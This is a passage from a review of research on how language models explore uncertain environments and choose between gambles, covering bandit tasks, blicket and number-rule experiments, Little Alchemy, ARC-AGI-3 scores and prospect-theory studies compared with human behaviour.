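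Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found nearly the opposite in Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. They told the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if the option with the highest calculated score was the right one, and it was in 87% of cases. Yet in those cases the model chose that option only 21% of the time. In 58% it made the greedy choice, which here meant the option with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

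By these definitions, the two choices can differ only when the model has never tried the highest-scoring option. So in most of these cases the model correctly worked out that it should try something new, but then chose a familiar option. The prompt told it which algorithm to use, so this doesn't show that it would have thought of the strategy by itself.

Differences between the two experiments may explain the disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B chose between two partners and was given the finished scores. Gemma 2 had to use the result of its own long calculation, and the right answer was often an option with no record. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time.

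### What extra training repaired

Without the UCB instructions, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 tried only about 65% of the ten options in 50-round games, and the 2-billion version tried 40%. They tried almost no new options after the first ten rounds. When they answered without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

When one option filled the record of past choices, the smallest model chose it up to 96% of the time regardless of its reward, much like the repetition seen in GPT-3. The largest model did this only 14% of the time but was still greedy, so repetition and greediness can occur separately.

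Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, made a choice and received the payoff as a reward. This reduced regret in both. The share of options the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and when the record contained only a few repeats, it chose the most frequent option 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still copied long runs of repeats and explored too little. Adding a bonus point during training for trying each new option raised the share of options tried further, from 50% to 70%.

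Making the model try every option once at the start was even simpler and worked better. With no extra training, the 27-billion-parameter version then did almost as well as UCB. This suggests that the model had explored too little, since it used the evidence well once it had it. However, the games were short. With 20 options, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, which the researchers attributed to the game ending before exploration could improve results.

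Rewarding a model for completing tasks can make it explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way in text-based worlds. When given no task, the model discovered 28.5% of the important places, objects and situations before training and 18.8% after.

### Options with meaningful names

A language model may have learned to associate an option's name with success or failure, whereas a bandit algorithm treats the name only as a label. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how these associations affect exploration in Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each game had three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the main condition, each option gave the same payoff every time, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

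Some games used random strings as names. Others used the ranks "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or descriptions whose value the model could guess, such as clothes suited to a customer. These ranks and descriptions either matched the payoffs or had the best and worst swapped. The table shows regret in the clothing version, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15, the same as a player would get in a ten-round game by trying each option once and then staying with the best.

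| Model | Random strings | Ranks, matching | Ranks, swapped | Descriptions, matching | Descriptions, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With swapped ranks, OLMo chose the worst option in every round of every game. It received 25 points each time and could not have known this was low without trying another option. Believing the label on the first turn is reasonable, and people might do the same, but the study did not test any. OLMo's mistake was that it never used a turn or two to check the label. Gemini usually checked, except when the descriptions were plausible but misleading. Each condition had only ten games, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

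The models explored much more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payoff, which made the averages −25, −50 and −75 but left the best option ahead by the same margin. How much a model explores therefore depends partly on whether a result looks good or bad in itself. Warning the models that names might mislead made them explore slightly more, and telling them to explore had a much larger effect. Both prompts usually raised regret when the names were accurate.

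The same sensitivity to names is useful when there are too many options to try. In Harris and Slivkins's exploration test, models picked a shortlist from 1,682 films, and the UCB algorithm then chose among the shortlisted films for 1,000 rounds. With ten films shortlisted, UCB earned 735 of a possible 1,000 points using Mistral-7B's list, 672 using Qwen2.5's and 570 using a random one. Picking a good shortlist is a different skill from returning to an uncertain option, so a model could be good at only one of them.

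### Longer searches and newer models

A model can settle too early even without noise. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested models including the GPT-5 family on search tasks with exact feedback. The score was the best result found by the end, so trying a bad option used up one of a fixed number of queries but did not lower the score. In one task, the model explored a tree in which some branches improved quickly and then levelled off, while others started low and ended high.

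GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum on the tree with 36 queries and 77% with 60. A program of a few lines that chose branches by the softmax rule reached 94% and 97%. GPT-5-mini scored lower with reasoning mode than without it on all three tasks in the study. Splitting the queries between several independent searches and keeping the best result raised the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that an ideal player could not gain from splitting on their tasks, so the improvement suggests that the models were committing too soon within each search.

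Later models differ widely in how they search. *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026) had models move around a canvas while seeing only part of it at a time. Claude-5-Fable covered most of the drawing with few repeat visits. On the harder level, GPT-5.6-Terra made an average of 61 moves, and 46% of them went back to places it had already seen.

In the most recent study, *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026), Karim and Keon gave five models a simulated laboratory and allowed them 60 noisy measurements to test new candidates or retest old ones. Each candidate was a string of four letters, and only 7% of the 160,000 possible strings worked. At the end, the model named the candidate it thought best. In some tests a formula determined how well each string worked, and in others the values came from real proteins, with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory.

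The table compares the models with a scripted rule that repeatedly makes small changes to its best candidate. The highest possible value is 8.76 in both landscapes.

| Player | Repeat tests, formula | Final pick, formula | Repeat tests, protein GB1 | Final pick, protein GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
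| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three of the models used most of their budget on candidates they had already tested. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per search. The same three models still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact, so caution about noise can't explain the repetition. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on the formula landscape, where it often picked a winner based on a single lucky reading.

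A summary of past results, which had helped GPT-4 succeed in the five-button experiment, changed the share of repeat tests by at most five percentage points here. A list of untried candidates reduced that share in all three models, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 and those of the scripted rule. Karim and Keon conclude that these models repeat tests because they run out of new candidates worth trying. This fits the film experiment, where the titles, unlike scrambled letters, gave the models a basis for choosing.

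GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five, came closest to a sensible balance. Its average pick on GB1 was better than the scripted rule's, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did worse than the rule on the formula landscape, mainly because it never measured the better candidates.

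## Exploring to learn how an environment works

A player in a bandit task knows what each choice does and only has to learn how much reward it gives. In an unfamiliar building or a new video game, the player may not know what its actions do, and it may get no reward until it finds out. Researchers who study this kind of exploration therefore need measures that don't depend on reward.

### Information, control and variety

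Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. If a player has N equally likely explanations and an observation leaves M of them, the gain is log₂(N/M) bits. For example, an observation that rules out half of the explanations gives 1 bit.

Empowerment is how much a player's actions can change what happens next. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, define the empowerment of a state s as

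E(s) = max I(S′; A | s).

A is the player's action and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, which here measures how much you can learn about the action from the state that follows. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. If four actions reliably lead to four different states, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If they all lead to the same state, or if the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action, empowerment is zero.

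The usual measure of the variety of states a player has visited is entropy, H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the share of time the player has spent in state s. Entropy is highest when the player has spread its time evenly over many states.

Suppose a player has spent four turns in each of two rooms. The first has a switch that is equally likely to work or to be broken, and the second has a ring of keys that the player knows will open four different doors. Through a window, the player can see all of a third room, which is bare. A player who wants information would flip the switch, which would give 1 bit. A player who wants control would take the keys. The player would learn nothing by picking them up, but could then open any of the four doors on the next turn, which is worth 2 bits of empowerment. A player who wants variety would enter the bare room. This would reveal nothing new and give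 the player nothing to do, but it would raise the entropy of the rooms visited from 1 bit to 1.39 bits.

Each measure can also reward unhelpful exploration. For example, an agent rewarded for variety might watch a screen of random static forever because it offers endless new states, even though the agent has no control over what appears.

### Choosing tests and drawing conclusions

A player can misunderstand an environment because it ran poor tests or because it misread the results of good ones. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates these two failures. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the one it thinks is biased, and only this final answer counts. Each round,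 the game blocks up to three of the buttons, so the player sometimes can't press the one it prefers.

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. A red from button A raises its chance to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%, and a second red raises it to 52%. A green is much stronger evidence, because the biased button shows green only 10% of the time. One green after two reds lowers A's chance to 18%, below the initial 25%.

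Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely button at the end. This strategy looks more like exploiting than exploring, and it wins 67.8% of games on average.

The researchers then worked out how often a perfect reasoner would have won using each player's own evidence. If a player wins 50% of its games and the perfect reasoner would have won 60%, the player's inference loss is 10 percentage points. Its sampling loss is 7.8 points, the gap between 60% and the optimum of 67.8%.

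Forty-six people each finished 100 games in a live competition and won about 61% of them. The best language models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues ran eight models both with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but sampling loss by 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning matched or beat people at inference. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

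Part of the contrast between 10.9 and 3.0 may come from the scale. A player who presses buttons at random still collects useful evidence, so bad sampling probably lowers the score less than bad inference does. Extended reasoning did change GPT-5's sampling a good deal. Without it, the buttons GPT-5 pressed were hardly more likely than chance to be the biased one, even late in a game, whereas with it the probability that a pressed button was the biased one rose to 61% by the end of the longest games.

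Models sometimes wasted a round by choosing a blocked button, which the human players' screen did not allow, but reasoning still helped inference more than sampling when the researchers excluded those games. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 when making final decisions, so the smaller benefit for sampling was not simply a result of thinking less about it. People followed the best strategy more closely than the models did, most clearly when the most likely button was blocked and they had to choose the next best.

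### Blicket machines

Developmental psychologists study a similar problem with a blicket detector, a toy machine that lights up when a player puts the right objects ("blickets") on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while an AND rule requires two or more together. The player has to work out both the rule and which objects are blickets.

Young children keep experimenting with such machines after they have turned them on. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, gave a virtual version with three objects to 85 children aged four and five. The children lit the machine in less than 30 seconds on average, then carried on for several minutes. They often repeated a combination or put the same objects on in a different order. An ideal learner who knew that only the two rules were possible would learn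 nothing from this, and the children's choices did not match such a learner's. But nobody had told the children that order didn't matter or that the machine was reliable, so some of the repeats may have been sensible tests.

Adults tend to assume an OR rule and to miss AND rules that children notice. Language models have shown the same bias. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by GX-Chen and colleagues in which models reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules.

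Earlier experiments had mostly shown adults a fixed series of results. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults would do better if they could choose the tests. They gave 306 adults a machine with four objects, renamed "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the task. A third of the adults ran their own tests, and a third watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests.

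Under the AND rule, 69% of the active group identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing their results. Planning an experiment seems to help only if the planner sees the result, and otherwise it may make the task harder.

AND rules are harder to discover because testing one object at a time reveals little about them. Suppose a player knows that exactly two of the four objects matter. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, AND and OR, so there are 12 explanations. A single object lights the machine under three of them. If the light comes on, the player gains 2 bits, but if it stays off, nine explanations remain and the player gains only 0.4 bits. Under an AND rule, it always stays off. Two objects together light the machine under six of the 12 explanations, so either result gives 1 bit. In the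 study, the player started with 32 explanations. Both people and the stronger models moved from single objects to combinations when the rule was AND.

Samiei and colleagues gave the active version to six models, with 24 games under each rule. In the table, a game counts as solved if the player got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | AND rule solved | OR rule solved | Tests per solved AND game |
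|---|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

All the models did worse under the AND rule, and for most of them the drop was much larger than for people. GPT-5 was the exception, solving more AND games than the average adult with slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remain below "top human" performance, but no model could have exceeded it, because they define top humans as participants who got everything right. The study cannot show whether choosing tests helps a model as it helped people, because it had no condition in which models watched someone else's tests.

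Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule partway through a game. They tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without added software. One addition, which guided the agent through stages of exploring, combining, reflecting and checking, accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. A second addition checked for signs that the old rule had stopped working and prompted the agent to investigate. This kept the agent from settling on an outdated rule, but it also meant the agent was not detecting the change entirely on its own.

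### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

Once a player has a guess, it may test only cases that fit that guess. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is the classic demonstration. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears "yes" and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong. The six people who got the rule right on their first announcement had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

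In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this with 11 model set-ups, including Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. Each played 80 games of up to 45 turns. The starting triple always fitted at least four plausible rules. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 11 proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that contradicted it, and set-ups with a higher ratio of contradicting to fitting triples tended to find the rule more often.

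Thinking mode is an exception to that pattern. It raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also found more rules while testing in a more one-sided way. Presumably all three models made better guesses from the answers they got. This matches the four-button game, in which reasoning improved inference more than it improved sampling.

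A low ratio isn't always a fault, because a test that fits the guess can expose a mistake when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. A player who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "going up by two" will discover the error by trying 1, 5, 9, which fits the guess but not the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that their hidden rules were generally broad.

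They also tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to make its next triple the opposite of the last in some respect. In the other, called Dual-Goal, they asked it to describe two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. The paper reports that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the average for the six set-ups that reasoned before answering. Among the five that answered directly, the opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25% and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Again, putting a strategy in the prompt mainly helped models that could work out how to use it. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on examples of the improved behaviour, and the benefit carried over to a blicket task.

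### Little Alchemy 2

In the button, blicket and number-rule tasks, the player tries to identify one hidden fact. The video game Little Alchemy 2 is more open-ended. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to make new elements, which they can combine in turn. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so trying pairs at random soon stops working.

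*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models with existing data from 29,493 human players. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from December 2024, found 177.

To see what guided the choices, Pan and colleagues scored each element on two properties. Uncertainty was high for elements the player had rarely used. Empowerment, in this study, meant how many new elements something could lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. The value of a pair is

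E(pair) = P(it works) × Σ P(the result is i) × E(i), summed over all elements i.

A pair with a 50% chance of making a human, and no chance of making anything else, has a value of 0.5 × 83 = 41.5. A pair that is certain to make an alien has a value of 1. This measure is looser than the mutual information defined earlier, but both are higher when a player keeps more possibilities open.

People's choices depended on both uncertainty and empowerment. The choices of GPT-4o and the Llama models depended on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the other models try more unfamiliar elements but didn't make them favour the more useful ones. In the published version of Pan and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek reasoning model went back over past attempts at length, whereas GPT-4o reasoned more briefly. Recipes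 for the game are easy to find online, so o1 may have recalled some of them rather than discovered them, although GPT-4o had presumably seen similar pages.

Pan and colleagues also suggest why models neglect empowerment. In Llama 3.1 70B, which processes its input through 80 layers in sequence, they found the clearest traces of uncertainty and the model's eventual choice in the first two layers, and the clearest traces of empowerment in layer 72. They conclude that the model makes its choice before it processes empowerment, and so "thinks too fast".

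That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The model's answer comes out of the last layer, so information at layer 72 can still affect it. When the researchers switched off the component most closely tied to empowerment, the model's choices depended on empowerment even less, which suggests that empowerment had some influence before. The behavioural result doesn't rely on this explanation, and o1's score shows that even in 2024 not all language models neglected empowerment.

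### Children and reinforcement-learning agents

Language models start these games already knowing what fire and water are. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to learn everything from experience, which is one reason researchers compare such agents with children.

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, proposed testing both in DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D mazes and puzzles. In their early results, children first explored a maze with no goal, then looked for a sweet in a maze with the same layout. Those who had explored most, covering up to 71% of the maze, found the sweet in 66 steps on average, compared with 95 for those who had covered about 22%. When searching for the sweet, the children made 96% of their choices as a depth-first search would, following each path to its end before going back to the last untried turning, compared with 90% when they had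 no goal.

Kosoy and colleagues had not yet reported any results for agents in these mazes. They predicted that agents would explore less systematically, because with most methods an agent must first find something interesting by chance and is then rewarded for going back to it.

Lidayan and colleagues made a fuller comparison in Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like game where players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. They analysed how 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal. They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. The first earned rewards for reaching the edge of familiar territory, a stand-in for information gain. The second earned rewards for the variety of states it visited, and the third for the game's own achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

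Adults explored better than both curiosity-driven agents on every measure. The agent rewarded for achievements matched adults fairly closely on the average number of achievements per game, though this was close to what its reward measured. Agents also needed more than 100 times as much play as people to reach similar performance. Part of this gap comes from prior knowledge, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before, while an agent has to discover basic facts such as that trees give wood.

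Human players who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. This may be due to how information gain was measured. Players scored more for actions they had rarely tried in a given state, so the first try added log 2 = 0.69 and the tenth only 0.10. A player could therefore score well by trying every useless action everywhere. The link with entropy may also be partly due to how it was measured, because Lidayan and colleagues counted the player's inventory as part of the state, so anyone who made more tools would automatically visit more states.

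Entropy rose quickly at the start and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do best to seek variety first and control later, although they did not train one that way. Their variety-seeking agent reached lower entropy than the other trained agents, even though it was meant to maximise entropy, so better methods of pursuing the same goal might narrow the gap with people. *Look Before You Leap* offers some support for this from language models. Its models explored more widely and did better on tasks when training on those tasks alternated with training that rewarded coverage of an environment.

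### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that tests all of these skills together. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026. People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

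The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on 17 November. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 also passed 97% in November.

The top scores depend on what a model can remember from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports this gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from the adapted setup. In the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

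Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, suggest that memory accounted for most of the difference. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including "none". ARC Prize regards the standard setup as the fairer way to compare companies' models. The adapted setup seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, since people don't forget their train of thought after every move.

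On 96% of levels in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more trial and error than people even after they could solve the games. The action count includes both exploring and carrying out a plan, so a model could make up for some wasted tests by playing perfectly once it understood the rules. But a model that explored as repetitively as those in earlier studies would have struggled to stay below the human median on nearly every level.

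These games are deterministic, so one try is often enough to show what an action does. In the four-button game, a single red result is weak evidence, so the player has to decide which button is worth pressing again. Guiomar and colleagues tested models of GPT-5's generation, and it is not yet known whether models that master ARC-AGI-3 would also choose their tests as well as people do when the evidence is noisy.

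## Choices between gambles with stated odds

In the tasks so far, players had to explore before they could choose well. When the experimenter states every amount and probability in advance, players have nothing to explore, and their choices depend on how they weigh money against risk.

The usual measure of a gamble is its expected value, the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of winning 4,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200. Someone who wanted the most money on average would take this gamble over a sure 3,000, but most people take the 3,000. Economists call this preference for the safer option risk aversion.

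### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain choices like this one. Most studies of language models use equations from a later version, which Tversky and Kahneman published in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992).

In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they own now. Their sensitivity diminishes with distance from that point, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more to them than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. They also show loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. The subjective value v of an amount x is

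v(x) = x^α if x is a gain, and −λ(−x)^α if x is a loss.

An α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, and a λ above 1 produces loss aversion.

People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and moderate and high ones as smaller. This is probability weighting, and the usual equation for it is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

A γ of 1 leaves the stated probabilities unchanged, and lower values distort them more. A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x).

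Tversky and Kahneman estimated an α of 0.88, a λ of 2.25, and a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses from people's choices. With these values, an 80% chance of a gain is weighted as about 61%. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth about 898, less than the sure 3,000, which is worth 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148. Diminishing sensitivity alone does not explain a preference for the sure sum, because the gamble would be worth more (about 1,183) if the 80% were taken at face value.

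If both options are losses, the same player prefers to gamble. An 80% chance of losing 4,000 is worth about −2,225, which is better than −2,583 for a sure loss of 3,000. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because λ multiplies the values of both options. It does matter when a gamble mixes gains with losses. With the 1992 values, a coin toss that could lose 100 becomes acceptable only when the possible win reaches about 270.

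The pattern reverses again for unlikely events. A 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, so the theory predicts that people will gamble on small chances of large prizes.

Because gains and losses depend on the reference point, rewording the options can change a choice even when the outcomes stay the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. For example, saving 200 of 600 people for certain means the same as letting 400 die, but people gamble more often when the options are described in terms of deaths.

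### GPT-3's gambles

Binz and Schulz gave their 13,000 gambles to four sizes of GPT-3 in 2022. Only the largest chose better than chance, and its choices still had higher regret than people's.

They then looked for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found by comparing people's answers to pairs of problems. GPT-3 showed three of them. Its choices changed depending on whether they involved gains or losses, and it chose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble with a slightly higher expected value. It also gave more weight to the difference between 1% and 2% than to the difference between 41% and 42%.

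All three fit prospect theory. But Kahneman and Tversky's problems are famous, so GPT-3 may have been repeating what people are known to choose.

### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

To make recall less likely, Ge and colleagues wrote three new pairs of gambles that resemble the classic ones. The second pair is close to the worked example.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
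| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The researchers also wrote a version of each pair with losses, swapped the order of the options, and asked for a bare answer, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical explanation. Together with versions that listed past outcomes, this made 324 questions per model. Six of the 20 models were snapshots of the OLMo 3 family at different stages of training.

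On these questions, the leading reasoning models chose much like a payoff maximiser, while the conversational models did not. Neither group closely resembled people. The order of the options, an irrelevant detail, strongly influenced the conversational models but had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

Most of the conversational models moved closer to the payoff maximiser when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the maximiser with either request. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards.

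They also report that conversational models were more sensitive than people to gain and loss framing. But turning a win of 100 into a loss of 100 changes the outcome, not just the wording. A payoff maximiser should switch options when this happens, since the better gamble to win is the worse one to lose. Their measure counts a player who switches as consistent, and the prospect-theory player in the worked example also switches. A low score therefore means that the conversational models tended to pick the same option whether they stood to win or to lose.

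### Past outcomes in place of odds

People often choose differently when they have to learn the odds from outcomes than when they are told them. To look for a similar effect in models, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The model read both lists and chose once, with no feedback. The researchers call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap.

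GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more. The leading conversational models moved sharply away from the payoff maximiser and towards human choices. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also moved far from the maximiser, so being a reasoning model was not enough to prevent this shift. People, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser when they saw past outcomes.

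Some of the gap may come from chance variation in the lists. In the first pair, the expected values differ by only 0.36, but one extra win of 100 in a list of 20 raises the average by 5, so a short list can easily make the worse option look better. The leading conversational models chose more like the maximiser with 100 outcomes than with 20, which fits this explanation.

Ge and colleagues identify training in mathematical reasoning as the likely cause of the split between the two groups. In the OLMo 3 snapshots, the reasoning version already chose like a payoff maximiser after its first stage of fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, and later stages changed little. But the developers built the 7-billion-parameter conversational version from that early reasoning model, and it still chose like other conversational models. Mathematical training therefore does not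 guarantee maximising choices if later training makes the model answer directly. The choices may depend on whether the model still writes out its working, which the experiment did not vary separately.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because it linked arithmetic to human choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a tiny language model of about 10 million parameters on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no ordinary text. In the main version, the most common probabilities were near 0 and 1 and the most common amounts were small, roughly as in everyday life.

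Zhu and colleagues then froze the model's weights and had it process the expected-value sums for gambles from the collection that GPT-3 had faced. They used its internal activity to predict what share of people had chosen each option. These predictions explained 70.8% of the variation in human choices, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory and 31.6% for expected value. Predictions from the same network without training explained 21.0%.

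The arithmetic model made no choices itself. A regression fitted to human data turned its internal activity into predictions, so these figures do not mean that the model chose like a person. The regression also had hundreds of numbers per gamble, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. The method made a large difference for Llama 3 70B, whose own choices explained 14.2% of the variation in human choices, while a regression on its internal activity explained 66.2%. Ge and colleagues compared models' own choices, so the two studies are compatible.

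The arithmetic model's internal scale for amounts flattened out as they grew and was steeper for losses, with a fitted λ of 1.4. Its scale for probabilities had a γ of 0.58, close to the human 0.61. Curves like those in prospect theory can therefore arise from how often different numbers occur, without any text about how people feel. These curves were not essential for predicting people's choices, though, since a version trained on evenly spread numbers had less human-like curves and still explained 69.3% of the variation.

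### The dispute over prospect theory

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, argues that prospect theory emerges in language models because human attitudes to risk are built into language. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses, and each version offered a safe, a medium and a risky option with equal expected values.

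In a scenario about a championship game, the models chose the safest play 89% of the time when they had a chance to win and the riskiest play 86% of the time when they faced defeat. They also took more risks to avoid losses in a maritime crisis and a border dispute. Whether they faced gains or losses made little difference in a scenario about a business merger, and the effect reversed in every model in one about changing careers. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared.

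These results show that the story affects the choices, but prospect theory can't explain why the pattern reverses when the topic is careers, because it predicts choices from gains, losses and odds. The championship versions also differed in more than wording, since the score was tied in one and the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other. A cautious play that saves half a point is useless to a team that far behind so late in the game, so taking a big risk may be good strategy.

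Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured loss aversion more directly. In June 2026, they asked nine models to choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Some gambles combined a possible win with a possible loss, which is necessary for estimating λ. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's work and 1.96 in a recent pooled analysis of human studies.

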